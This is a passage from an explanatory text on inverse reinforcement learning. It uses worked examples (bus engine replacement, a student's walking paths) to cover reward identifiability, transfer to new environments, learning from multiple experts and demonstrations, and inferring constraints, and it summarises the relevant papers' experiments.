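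At high mileage, the false rewards predict that the owner will replace the engine more often than the true rewards do, even though the analyst overstated the cost of replacing a worn engine. The false rewards assign 8.15 to a low-mileage engine in every period, and in the new environment such an engine will stay at low mileage, so paying 5 to get one seems well worth it.

The analyst might want to know how much the owner should pay for the change. Starting with a low-mileage engine, the total value before the change is 23.03 under both sets of rewards. After the change, it is 36.7 under the true rewards and 81.5 under the false ones. An analyst using the false rewards would therefore value the change at 58.4 when it is worth 13.7.

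More data would not reveal the mistake. After 1,000 periods at each mileage, the sampling error in the estimate of 3.65 is about 0.2 and shrinks as the log grows, but the error of 4.5 from the anchor stays the same. Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't rule out any behaviour. That is correct for the environment in which the owner made the choices, but an analyst who uses the reward in another environment is assuming that the anchor is true of the owner's costs.

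An error in the anchor is harmless if it is the same in every state. If the analyst had set the reward for replacing at −5 at both mileages, every other reward would also have dropped by 5, and the predictions would have been right. An error makes the predictions wrong only if it differs between states and the transitions or the discount factor also change. If the owner's choices only became noisier, the bonuses and charges would still cancel.

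If no payoff is known, the log is consistent with any replacement probability between 0 and 100 per cent for a low-mileage engine, depending on the potential we choose. For example, setting V to 0 in both states gives the reward log π(a|s) from the driver example, which keeps the predicted rate at 10 per cent. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly make this kind of choice by treating the value function as constant. This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

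### Assuming that only the state matters

Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that the reward depends only on the state, instead of relying on a known payoff. Any two actions in the same state therefore have the same immediate reward.

The method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learner, while the learner tries to make its transitions look like the demonstrator's. The classifier gives each transition from s to s′ a score of the form

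g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s),

where g is supposed to become the reward and h to absorb any shaping. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two, and the score equals log π(a|s), the log of the demonstrator's choice probability. Kang points out that this is nothing new, since anyone could estimate the same quantity by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action. Whatever the method adds must come from splitting the score into g and h.

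Kang shows that the split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** If g can also depend on the action, every shaped version of the reward fits equally well.
- **Transitions are deterministic.** The score depends on which state actually comes next, but log π(a|s) does not. If chance affects the next state, there may be no g and h that make the two equal.
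- **The environment is sufficiently connected.** Link two states whenever the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. These links must join all the states together, and every state must be reachable in one step from some state.
- **Training reaches the exact solution.** Otherwise the score partly reflects the learner's own policy at that point in training.

The connection condition fails if a company has two garages and never moves buses between them. The method can then add one constant to all the rewards in one garage and a different constant to those in the other without affecting any choice. If the company later allowed transfers, the inferred rewards might wrongly favour one garage. A known payoff in every state would prevent this by fixing the level of reward in both garages.

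A 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues relaxes the requirement of deterministic transitions by using the expected value of h at the next state. Kang notes that this lets the score handle random transitions but does not by itself make the reward identifiable. The actions must also lead to sufficiently different distributions over next states. Otherwise a non-constant potential could have the same expected value after every action, and the data would not reveal it.

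The engine example satisfies the conditions on transitions and connections, but not the one on rewards. Each action leads to the same next state from either mileage. If the reward depended on mileage alone, the advantage of keeping over replacing would be the same at both mileages, and so would the replacement rate. In the log, the rate is 10 per cent at one mileage and 50 per cent at the other. We can therefore use a long log to reject the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, but we could not refute the anchor with any log from this environment.

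However, a false assumption doesn't always show up in the log. Suppose that keeping an engine is really worth 0.85 more than replacing it at either mileage, so the owner replaces 30 per cent of engines regardless of mileage. A reward that depends on the state alone fits this behaviour perfectly if it is 0.94 higher at high mileage than at low mileage. This reward misrepresents the owner's wish to avoid the price of a new engine as a preference for high mileage. If mileage stopped rising, an owner with the inferred reward would be indifferent between keeping and replacing a low-mileage engine, so the predicted replacement rate would be 50 per cent instead of 30.

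The choice between the two assumptions depends on what we know about the task. For a robot that only has to reach a location, it may be reasonable to assume that the reward depends only on where the robot is. When actions have costs, as in engine replacement, a known payoff is the more natural partial goal. We can also combine an anchor with adversarial IRL. Kang shows that if transitions are deterministic, the classifier's score gives the choice probabilities and the anchor then identifies the reward, even when the reward depends on the action.

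### Estimating the reward from a log

The two-state calculation used exact probabilities. With real data, an analyst has to estimate them, often for a very large number of states. To deal with this, Rust described the reward with a formula that has only a few parameters. His algorithm has two nested loops. The outer loop proposes parameters, and the inner loop computes the state values and choice probabilities that follow from them. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices more likely.

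The inner loop needs much more computation as the state gets more detailed. With ten levels for each measurement, one measurement gives ten states and six give a million. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided the inner loop by starting from the observed choice probabilities, as we did above. Their method can estimate V by simulating an owner who takes the anchor action in every period, and adding up the terms −log π(replace|s) along the way. The simulated owner must take the anchor action every time, even though the real owner rarely does, because the equation for V follows the anchor's transitions.

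Both methods need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions. An analyst who wants to use the reward in a new environment also needs that environment's transition probabilities.

### Carrying the reward to a new environment

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how estimation errors in one environment affect decisions in another. The data are expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary records, without rewards, from a target environment. The two environments may differ in their transitions, their discount factors and the amount of noise in the agent's choices. They share a reward function, which an anchor distinguishes from the others that fit the demonstrations.

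The obvious approach, which Hao and colleagues call the modular estimator, is to estimate the reward in the source environment and then plan in the target environment as if the estimate were correct. Their alternative, the coupled estimator, solves the equations for both environments together. With unlimited data the two would give the same answer, but small errors affect them differently.

A fitted model rarely satisfies the source equations exactly. The modular estimator includes any remaining discrepancy in the reward, so when the discrepancy is small, the error in the target environment is roughly proportional to it. Near the correct solution, solving the source and target equations together is equivalent to calculating how far the discrepancy has shifted the reward and subtracting that shift from the target equation. This removes the proportional part of the error and leaves only smaller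 effects.

Coupling does not remove errors in the estimated transition probabilities or in the estimates of how often the expert takes each action. It also requires solving a larger problem, and the source data must cover the states that matter in the target environment. Hao and colleagues therefore don't claim coupling is better on every dataset.

The researchers tested both estimators on a simulator of sepsis treatment. The simulated patient has 128 possible states, and the clinician chooses among eight treatments by giving or withholding each of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each episode lasts 20 steps. To create the target environment, the researchers changed how the patient's condition evolves, the discount factor and the noise level. They used "no treatment" as the anchor.

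The most demanding comparison used 2,500 episodes from the source environment and 25,000 from the target. The table shows the results when the target agent's choices had little noise (σ = 0.05, compared with 1 for the expert), averaged over ten datasets with ten training runs each. Regret is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one.

| | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the target action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
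| Squared error in the target state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Squared error in the source reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled estimator predicts the value of the patient's state with about one-twelfth the squared error. But it barely improves treatment, reducing regret by about 2 per cent here and by 1 to 4 per cent across the three noise levels tested. The choice of treatment depends on how the values of different actions compare, so an estimator can get the values badly wrong and still choose nearly as well. The greater accuracy would matter more to someone who needed the values themselves, such as the analyst deciding what to pay for an engine that stays at low mileage.

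A third version of the method shows how much the recovered reward depends on the anchor. It starts from the modular solution and learns a correction using both environments. Its target values are about as accurate as the coupled estimator's, but the squared error in its recovered reward is 18.6, compared with 4.76 for the coupled estimator. Hao and colleagues trace the difference to the no-treatment action, where the squared error in the source values is 489 for this version and 122 for the coupled one. The method recovers each treatment's reward by comparing it with no treatment, so an error in the no-treatment value affects every treatment's reward.

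The experiment takes the anchor as given, and its error measures would not detect a false one. In a real hospital, setting the reward for no treatment to 0 in every state would mean that an untreated patient close to death is doing as well at that moment as one who has almost recovered. If the true reward reflects the patient's health, this is the same kind of mistake as the −5 at high mileage. The resulting reward would fit the clinicians' past decisions perfectly, but it could mislead anyone who used it after the course of the disease or the effects of the drugs had changed.

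Hao and colleagues describe a way to measure the known payoff, or anchor, instead of assuming it. The anchor can be the average reward under a known way of choosing actions, such as standard care, rather than the reward of a single action. Suppose a hospital has records of patients' states and outcomes under standard care. If those outcomes measure the same reward that the clinicians were pursuing, the average outcome in each state can serve as the anchor.

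## Getting more from trajectories: new environments, other tasks and deliberate teaching

With records of the same owner running buses whose mileage had stopped rising, the analyst would have seen that −5 was the wrong reward for replacing a worn engine. Trajectories from a second environment can therefore provide some of the information that a stated goal would, and sometimes all of it.

### The same person in a different environment

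The driver with two roads is the easy case. From the log at a toll of 3 dollars, we got the equation 10m − 3t = 1. If the toll rises to 5 dollars and the bridge's share falls to 58 per cent, then 10m − 5t is about 0.33, and subtracting gives 2t = 0.67. So we can work out, without asking the driver, that a dollar is worth 0.33 and a minute 0.2.

That calculation assumes that only minutes and tolls count. In the engine example, a second environment can help without such an assumption or a known payoff. One log does not determine V(low) and V(high). Raising both by the same amount only adds a constant to every reward, so the missing number is V(low) − V(high), which is how much more a low-mileage engine is worth to the owner than a high-mileage one.

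Now suppose the mileage stops rising, so that the choice at low mileage depends only on the immediate rewards. The owner replaces 2.5 per cent of low-mileage engines, which implies that keeping one is better than replacing it by 3.65. In the original environment the owner replaced 10 per cent, which implies an advantage of only 2.20. The difference of 1.45 is the discounted loss from having a high-mileage engine next period instead of a low-mileage one, so V(low) − V(high) = 1.45/0.9 = 1.61. The formula for R(s,a) then gives all four rewards, up to a common constant. The reward for replacing comes out the same at both mileages, which we previously had to assume.

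Cao and colleagues, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result for maximum-entropy demonstrators. Two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − β E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − β̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)],

where the marks denote the second environment, can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. In other words, no shaping that matters in one environment is also a shaping in the other.

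The definition is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test on a matrix that has one row for each state and action and one column for each unknown value. With n states and two environments there are 2n columns, and the two logs identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the engine, the matrix is:

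| | Low, mileage rises | High, mileage rises | Low, mileage fixed | High, mileage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at low | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Replace at low | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keep at high | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Replace at high | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The first two columns add up to the same numbers as the last two, which reflects the unavoidable constant. The columns have no other dependence, so the rank is 3, as required.

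Observing a second owner with the same rewards but a different discount factor would also be enough to identify the rewards. An owner who considered only the present period would replace 2.5 per cent of low-mileage engines and 19 per cent of high-mileage ones, and the analyst could infer the immediate rewards directly from these rates. The analyst has to know both discount factors, and the actions must differ enough in where they lead. The company with two separate garages fails the second condition, because a different constant can still be added to the rewards in each garage.

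A second environment that is nearly the same as the first is not much use in practice. The analyst has to divide a small difference in behaviour by a small difference in transitions, so sampling errors can dominate the result. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to errors in estimated transition probabilities, so they give a stricter test that requires a margin larger than those errors could produce.

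### What no second environment can settle

Suppose the driver's state includes the weather, and we add 10 to every reward on rainy days. Driving does not affect the weather, so the added reward changes none of the driver's choices, however we alter the roads. Rolland and colleagues prove that we cannot identify the reward from any number of experts when the state includes a variable that their actions do not affect, even if that variable behaves differently between environments.

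A learner that only has to choose roads can ignore this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. In their simulated windy grid with 400 states, watching four experts under different wind distributions was enough to learn optimal behaviour under any other distribution. The inferred rewards were still wrong by amounts that depended on the wind, which would matter to someone who wanted to know how much the agent values calmer weather.

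They found the same in a model of a company that invests while its productivity fluctuates. The matrix had rank 552, below the required 799, but the reward still predicted the company's behaviour in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. Extra experts could not identify the reward, but two were enough to identify the weights exactly once the researchers specified that profit was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment.

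### Choosing the experiment

These results rely on demonstrators who vary their choices. For a perfect agent, Amin and Singh show how much a learner can infer by designing environments that tighten the inequalities. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, which doesn't reveal whether another square, y, is worthless or just worth less than x. The learner can test this by rearranging the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y, and the discount factor is 0.8, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, as much as x.

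If the learner can choose any transitions, it can do much better. It first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The α at which the agent switches from one option to the other shows where the state lies between the best and the worst. The learner can test all the states at once and halve the range of possible values for each α every time, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε.

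Gambles would also show how heavily a rocket pilot penalises death relative to discomfort, which ordinary flights left open. A pilot with penalties of 10 for discomfort and 1,000 for death would accept certain discomfort to avoid any risk of death above 1 per cent, so observing the risk of death at which the pilot switches would reveal the ratio. This would require either a simulator that the pilot took seriously or passengers willing to face a real risk of death.

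Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also tested a learner that could only add walls to a maze of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method using a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the square it got most wrong. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible, that error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 when the mazes were drawn at random. In this comparison the learner saw the agent's whole policy in each maze, which is more than a few trajectories would show.

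### A series of tasks with corrections

A learner can also observe someone doing different tasks, without moving any walls. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into two parts. The unknown part, θ, stays the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. The learner knows the other part, the task reward R, which changes from task to task. The person acts optimally for θ + R. In the paper's example, R rewards a car for parallel parking, but a car that maximised R alone might box in its neighbours.

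A learner that can choose the tasks can estimate θ by varying the task reward R. Suppose boxing in a neighbour adds an unknown amount between −1 and 1 to the driver's reward. The learner offers a task reward for using the tight space and sees whether the driver accepts. Each answer halves the range, so ten demonstrations narrow it to about 0.002. The known R also fixes the scale of θ, because doubling θ while R stays the same would change the driver's choices. Only an additive constant remains undetermined. If the learner varies only the environment, a perfect agent's demonstrations leave the scale undetermined too.

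In the more realistic version, the learner has to take the tasks as they come. It proposes a policy for each one. If the policy falls short of the person's own by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. Let x* and x be the discounted shares of time that the person's policy and the learner's policy spend in each state, and let c be the learner's current estimate of θ. Then

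(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the person's policy is better by more than ε, and

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the learner thought its own policy was at least as good.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the task reward and leaves (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The true θ must lie on one side of a plane through c, so the learner can discard everything on the other side.

With one unknown weight, every mistake halves the remaining interval. With d weights, the learner encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid, takes its centre as the next estimate, and reduces its volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))) with every mistake. It never discards a candidate whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink indefinitely. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

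2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

which grows as d² log(d/ε). For an ε of 0.1, this allows 48 mistakes with two weights and 1,064 with ten, however many thousands of tasks the learner faces. These are worst cases, but Amin and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently awkward series of tasks will cause any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

The cancellation requires the learner to know the task reward R. If it had the wrong R, the subtraction would leave an error, and the learner could discard the true θ. The bound limits the number of mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner ever identifies θ. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. Its next mistake may come much later, when the task changes.

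The protocol takes more work when it uses trajectories. After the learner acts, the person flags a bad action and demonstrates from the state where it happened, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach that state. Since one trajectory may be unrepresentative, the learner combines a batch of corrections before discarding anything, which multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε².

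### A handful of demonstrations and many related tasks

Sometimes nobody can write down a reward function for a task, but recordings exist of people doing similar tasks. In 2019, Kelvin Xu and colleagues proposed using earlier tasks to learn a good initial reward function, which a single step of gradient descent could adapt to a new task. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that such "meta-learning" methods typically require practice in the environments of the earlier tasks. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms but be unable to rebuild those rooms for practice.

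Their own method needs only the recordings, a few demonstrations of the new task, and practice in its environment. It gives the learner the reward

d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

The first term comes from a classifier that receives a demonstration of a task and estimates whether an expert at that task would take action a in state s. The classifier trains on all the tasks, so this term carries over what they have in common. The second term mainly serves to guide the learner's practice. It rewards progress back towards states that experts visit in the new task, and p estimates how far away those states are. This term would be potential shaping if there were no discounting, but discounting leaves a penalty for staying far from the expert's states.

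Liu and Zhang tested the method in simulation on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a robot arm. They varied details such as the starting positions of the agent and the objects. The related recordings were 200 demonstrations per task, covering three other tasks for the maze and the blocks and ten others for the robot arm. The last column of the table gives the best of nine other methods on each task.

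| Task | Demonstrations of the new task | Liu and Zhang's method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Stack blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Lock door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Unlock door | 5 | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Slide plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Open door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Pull lever | 25 | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Press button behind wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |

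The average success rate is 81.2 per cent, which is 24.7 points above the best alternative for each task. Some of the individual comparisons are weak. For locking the door, the 95 per cent confidence interval over five training runs is plus or minus 31.8 points, so the lead of 5.6 points means little. The related recordings seem to matter, because without them the method did about as well in most environments as with the second term alone. Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage for the method over ordinary ones when there are 200 demonstrations of the new task.

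These figures measure success at the task, and an agent rewarded for resembling an expert can succeed even if the reward does not capture what the expert wants. Liu and Zhang do not test whether their reward would still favour the right actions if the environment's dynamics changed.

### When the demonstrator is teaching

All the demonstrators so far were just doing the task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked whether people act differently when they want someone to learn from them. In their model, a teacher imagines an observer who watches a trajectory j and infers the probability P(R|j) of each possible reward function R. The teacher then chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to P(R|j)^α, where R is now the true reward. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the trajectory that best reveals R.

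The first experiment had 59 usable participants, recruited online. Each moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. If the goal is in the upper right and there is another in the lower right, going up first rules out the lower one sooner than going right first. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the teachers chose the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. The teachers did this even though anyone who watched to the end would see which goal they reached.

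The second experiment, with 58 usable participants, was closer to the problem of unstated penalties. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. Someone who walks straight to the goal over white tiles doesn't show which colours are safe. The teachers walked back and forth across the safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. Despite these detours, the teachers won about as many points as the other group.

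Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm that did not account for teaching. Its estimates of the tile rewards were closer to the truth with the teachers' trajectories. The researchers show the size of the improvement only in a chart, without giving a number. They had restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. Without this restriction, it might have inferred from the loops on orange tiles that those tiles had a positive reward.

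This could be a problem in the rocket example. A pilot who wanted to teach the agent that the dice don't matter could overshoot the station on purpose and lose the dice. But an agent that assumed the pilot was flying efficiently would conclude that getting rid of the dice was worth the extra turns. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know that the flight was a lesson, or that nobody gains anything by losing dice.

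### What this costs compared with asking

The owner of the buses can say in one sentence that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage. To establish this from behaviour, the analyst needs a second environment and its transition probabilities, and then about 1,000 periods at low mileage in that environment to estimate the 3.65 to within about 0.2. Repeated IRL needs someone to judge every task and correct the mistakes. Liu and Zhang's method needs 600 or 2,000 related recordings and millions of steps of practice. Teaching takes the least extra work, only a few detours, but the teacher has to guess what the learner is unsure about.

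Some parts of a goal are much easier to state than others. Amin and colleagues assume that people can specify a reward for parking but would struggle to describe good driving in general. In that case it makes sense to specify the reward for the task and infer what good driving involves from demonstrations, or to look for prohibitions that several tasks share.

Checking a statement also takes less data than inferring the rewards without it. The analyst would need fewer than 1,000 periods in the new environment to catch the mistaken −5. In 200 periods at low mileage, there would be about five replacements under the true rewards and almost certainly none under the false ones.

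## A known task with unknown prohibitions

People can often say what a task is for but not list everything they would avoid while doing it. A constraint is a state, action or feature that the demonstrator avoids regardless of the reward. A learner that knows the task reward can infer constraints by looking for places where the demonstrator gave up reward, as the driver did by avoiding the street past the school. Researchers call this constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning when the learner also trains a policy that obeys the constraints it infers.

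*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that most researchers in the field take the reward as known and infer only the constraints, because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations. Constraints can be hard, meaning that no trajectory may break them, or soft, meaning that they limit only the average cost, like a rule that a driver may use five litres of fuel per trip on average.

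### Why ruling out a path makes the log more likely

The basic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). Suppose a student can walk to a lecture hall by one of three paths. Based on time alone, the rewards are 10 for the path across the lawn, 9 for the path round the pond and 7 for the road. An observer who knows these rewards sees the student take the pond path on ten walks out of ten, and wonders whether the lawn is off limits.

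Scobee and Sastry start from a "nominal" model, which contains the map and the task reward but not the constraints. They use the maximum-entropy model with the noise σ set to 1. If each action has only one possible outcome, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) then has probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ))/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available trajectories. For the student, this gives 70.5 per cent for the lawn, 26 per cent for the pond and 3.5 per cent for the road. The probability of ten walks in a row round the pond is about one in 700,000.

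If we remove the lawn from the model, the pond path is still worth 9, but Z is smaller because the lawn no longer contributes to it. The probability of the pond path rises to 88 per cent, and that of the whole log to 28 per cent.

Let p be the total probability of the trajectories that a constraint would rule out. Adding the constraint multiplies the probability of every remaining trajectory by 1/(1 − p), so it multiplies the probability of N demonstrations that satisfy it by 1/(1 − p)ᴺ. Scobee and Sastry therefore look for the constraint with the largest p that does not rule out any demonstration. If all constraints were equally probable before the demonstrations, this one is the most probable after them. A single demonstration that crosses the lawn would exclude the constraint against crossing it, because the demonstrations would have probability zero under that constraint.

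### Choosing constraints one at a time

If the learner could forbid any set of states and actions, it would always fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything they don't contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature at a time. For each candidate, their algorithm computes the share of trajectories under the current model that include it at least once. Of the candidates that appear in no demonstration, it forbids the one with the largest share, then recomputes the shares and repeats.

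This greedy procedure may not find the best combination of constraints, but after i steps, its constraints rule out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ times as much probability as the best set of i constraints would. This bound is 75 per cent for two constraints and 70 per cent for three, and it never falls below 63 per cent.

The algorithm stops adding constraints when the best remaining candidate would not reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence by more than a threshold. This divergence measures how badly the model predicts the distribution of the demonstrations. Adding a constraint reduces it by −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the current model assigns to the trajectories that the constraint rules out. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm adds a constraint only if p is at least 9.5 per cent.

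Forbidding the lawn reduces the divergence by 1.22. The model then predicts that the student will take the road on 12 per cent of walks. The log contains no such walk, so forbidding the road reduces the divergence by another 0.13, and the algorithm forbids it too. This is a mistake if the student has nothing against the road and just rarely needs it.

The mistake is easy to make with few demonstrations. If a student avoided only the lawn, there would still be a 28 per cent chance that none of ten walks used the road. With 100 walks, the chance would be about three in a million. But the stopping rule does not depend on the number of walks, so the algorithm forbids the road after ten such walks just as it would after a thousand.

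### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agents travelled from the bottom left to the bottom right. They could also move diagonally, and they lost reward in proportion to the distance they covered. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified constraints of all three kinds, on a feature, an action and states. It did not find every constraint, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. Missing this ban would matter for a learner sent from the goal to the upper-left corner, because the move would shorten its route.

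False constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false.

The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide. They had to infer the task reward, which they did from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but enough to make a route through any part of the obstacle unlikely. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but probably more of the open floor too.

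This algorithm checks each state and action separately, which is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network to score any state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The method alternates between training a policy under the current scores and adjusting the scores to make the policy behave more like the demonstrator. A simulated four-legged robot learned this way to stay out of a region behind it. The learned constraint also worked for a robot with a different body and for one with two disabled legs. Two comparison methods also kept these robots out of the region, but they forbade so much else that the robots earned less reward than ones that ignored the constraint.

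### A prohibition or a penalty

A penalty just above 1 for crossing the lawn would also explain why the student goes round the pond. With a penalty of 1.1, the lawn route is worth 8.9 and the pond route 9. If the student always takes the best path, both explanations fit every walk in the log equally well, but they make different predictions once the values or the map change.

| Situation | Penalty of 1.1 on the lawn | Lawn forbidden |
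|---|---|---|
| As in the log: lawn 10, pond 9, road 7 | Pond | Pond |
| Late for an exam: lawn 10, pond 5, road −5 | Lawn | Pond |
| Pond path closed: lawn 10, road 7 | Lawn | Road |

Either prediction can cause harm if it is wrong. If the university has banned walking on the lawn because it was just sown, a robot that learned the penalty will still cross it when in a hurry and trample the seedlings. But if the student only dislikes wet shoes, a robot that learned the prohibition will take the long way round even when it is fetching a defibrillator.

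A longer log helps a little if the student's choices vary. Suppose the only options are the lawn and the pond. Under the maximum-entropy model, a student with a penalty of 1.1 would cross the lawn on almost half of all walks. Ten walks without the lawn would be less than 5 per cent likely under any penalty below about 2, so they are evidence of a larger one. A hundred times as many walks raise that threshold only to about 6.8. The log therefore gives a lower bound on the penalty, as the rocket pilots' flights did, but we cannot infer from it whether the student would cross the lawn to gain 20.

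### Whether constraints need a method of their own

Most methods for continuous control treat the constraint as a cost c(s,a) and solve three nested problems. The outermost one searches for the cost function. The middle one adjusts a multiplier λ, raising it as long as the policy breaks the constraint. The innermost one trains a policy to maximise r − λc, where r is the known task reward. If J(π,f) is the expected total of f under a policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy, the whole problem is

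max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier λ is unnecessary at this stage, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the cost function c. They prove that if the learner may choose any positive multiple of a cost function, leaving λ out does not change the problem's optimal value. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL in which the learner already knows part of the reward.

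They tested this on an existing benchmark with five simulated robots, most of which had to keep their position within a limit. They measured the reward a robot earned before it first broke the constraint, and the share of episodes in which it broke the constraint. The researchers summarised each measure across the five robots in four ways, including the mean and the median. Their basic method broke the constraint significantly less often than a standard three-level method by three of the four summaries.

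An extended version did better still. It pushed the learned cost towards zero wherever the demonstrator had gone, estimated future reward and future cost separately, and periodically reset part of the network. It earned significantly more reward than the standard method on all four summary measures and broke the constraint significantly less often on three.

The results for individual robots are much less certain. Each method had only five training runs per robot, and for two of the robots the confidence intervals of the two approaches overlap on both measures. The two approaches also used different algorithms to train their policies, which may explain some of the difference. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that ordinary IRL can compete with the three-level methods, but they don't claim that it is always better.

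The benchmark tests a robot in the environment where it learned the constraint. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the environment changes. They compare an inferred constraint with a "reward correction", a fixed term that the learner adds to the known reward to make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. The penalty of 1.1 on the lawn is a reward correction.

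In the original environment, the correction is easier to learn. Suppose there are S states and A actions, the discount factor is β, the largest possible reward is R, and the learner can sample any state and action it likes. To reach an accuracy of ε, Yue and colleagues show that the learner needs at most about

4β²R²SA / ((1 − β)⁴ε²) samples for a correction, and

β²C²SA / ((1 − β)⁶ε²) samples for a constraint,

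ignoring logarithmic terms. The second bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − β)², which is 100 when β is 0.9 and 10,000 when β is 0.99. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that a constraint always takes more data.

Identifying constraints takes more work because a correction may penalise anything the demonstrator did not do, while a constraint forbids an action only if it would have earned more than the demonstrator's own behaviour. The lawn meets this stricter definition and the road does not. The learner therefore has to estimate how much every action would have earned. The constant C is larger when some actions would have earned almost the same as the demonstrator's behaviour, because the learner then has trouble telling whether they would have earned slightly more or slightly less.

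A constraint works better than a correction when the agent moves to a new environment. If an action is forbidden but rewarding in both environments, a hard constraint inferred in the old one will prevent the agent from taking it in the new one. Yue and colleagues prove that a correction has no such guarantee. It fails when the change in rewards or transitions raises the forbidden action's long-run value, relative to the permitted actions, by more than the margin the correction left, which is 0.1 in the lawn example.

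In their example, an unsafe path is worth 2 and a safe path is worth 1. A correction of −1.1 lowers the unsafe path to 0.9, below the safe path. If the unsafe path then becomes worth 2.1 and the safe one 0.9, the same correction lowers the unsafe path only to 1, so the agent takes it.

The experiments used four 7 by 7 grids with forbidden squares between the start and the goal. In the original grids, the agent moved randomly 5 per cent of the time and the goal was worth 1. In the new ones, it moved randomly 10 per cent of the time and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively. The corrections converged faster in the original grids but led to violations in the new ones. With the inferred constraints, violations fell to zero in the new grids and the rewards approached the demonstrator's. This was a hard test for the corrections, because multiplying the goal's value by as much as 15 also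 multiplies the gain from taking a shortcut to it.

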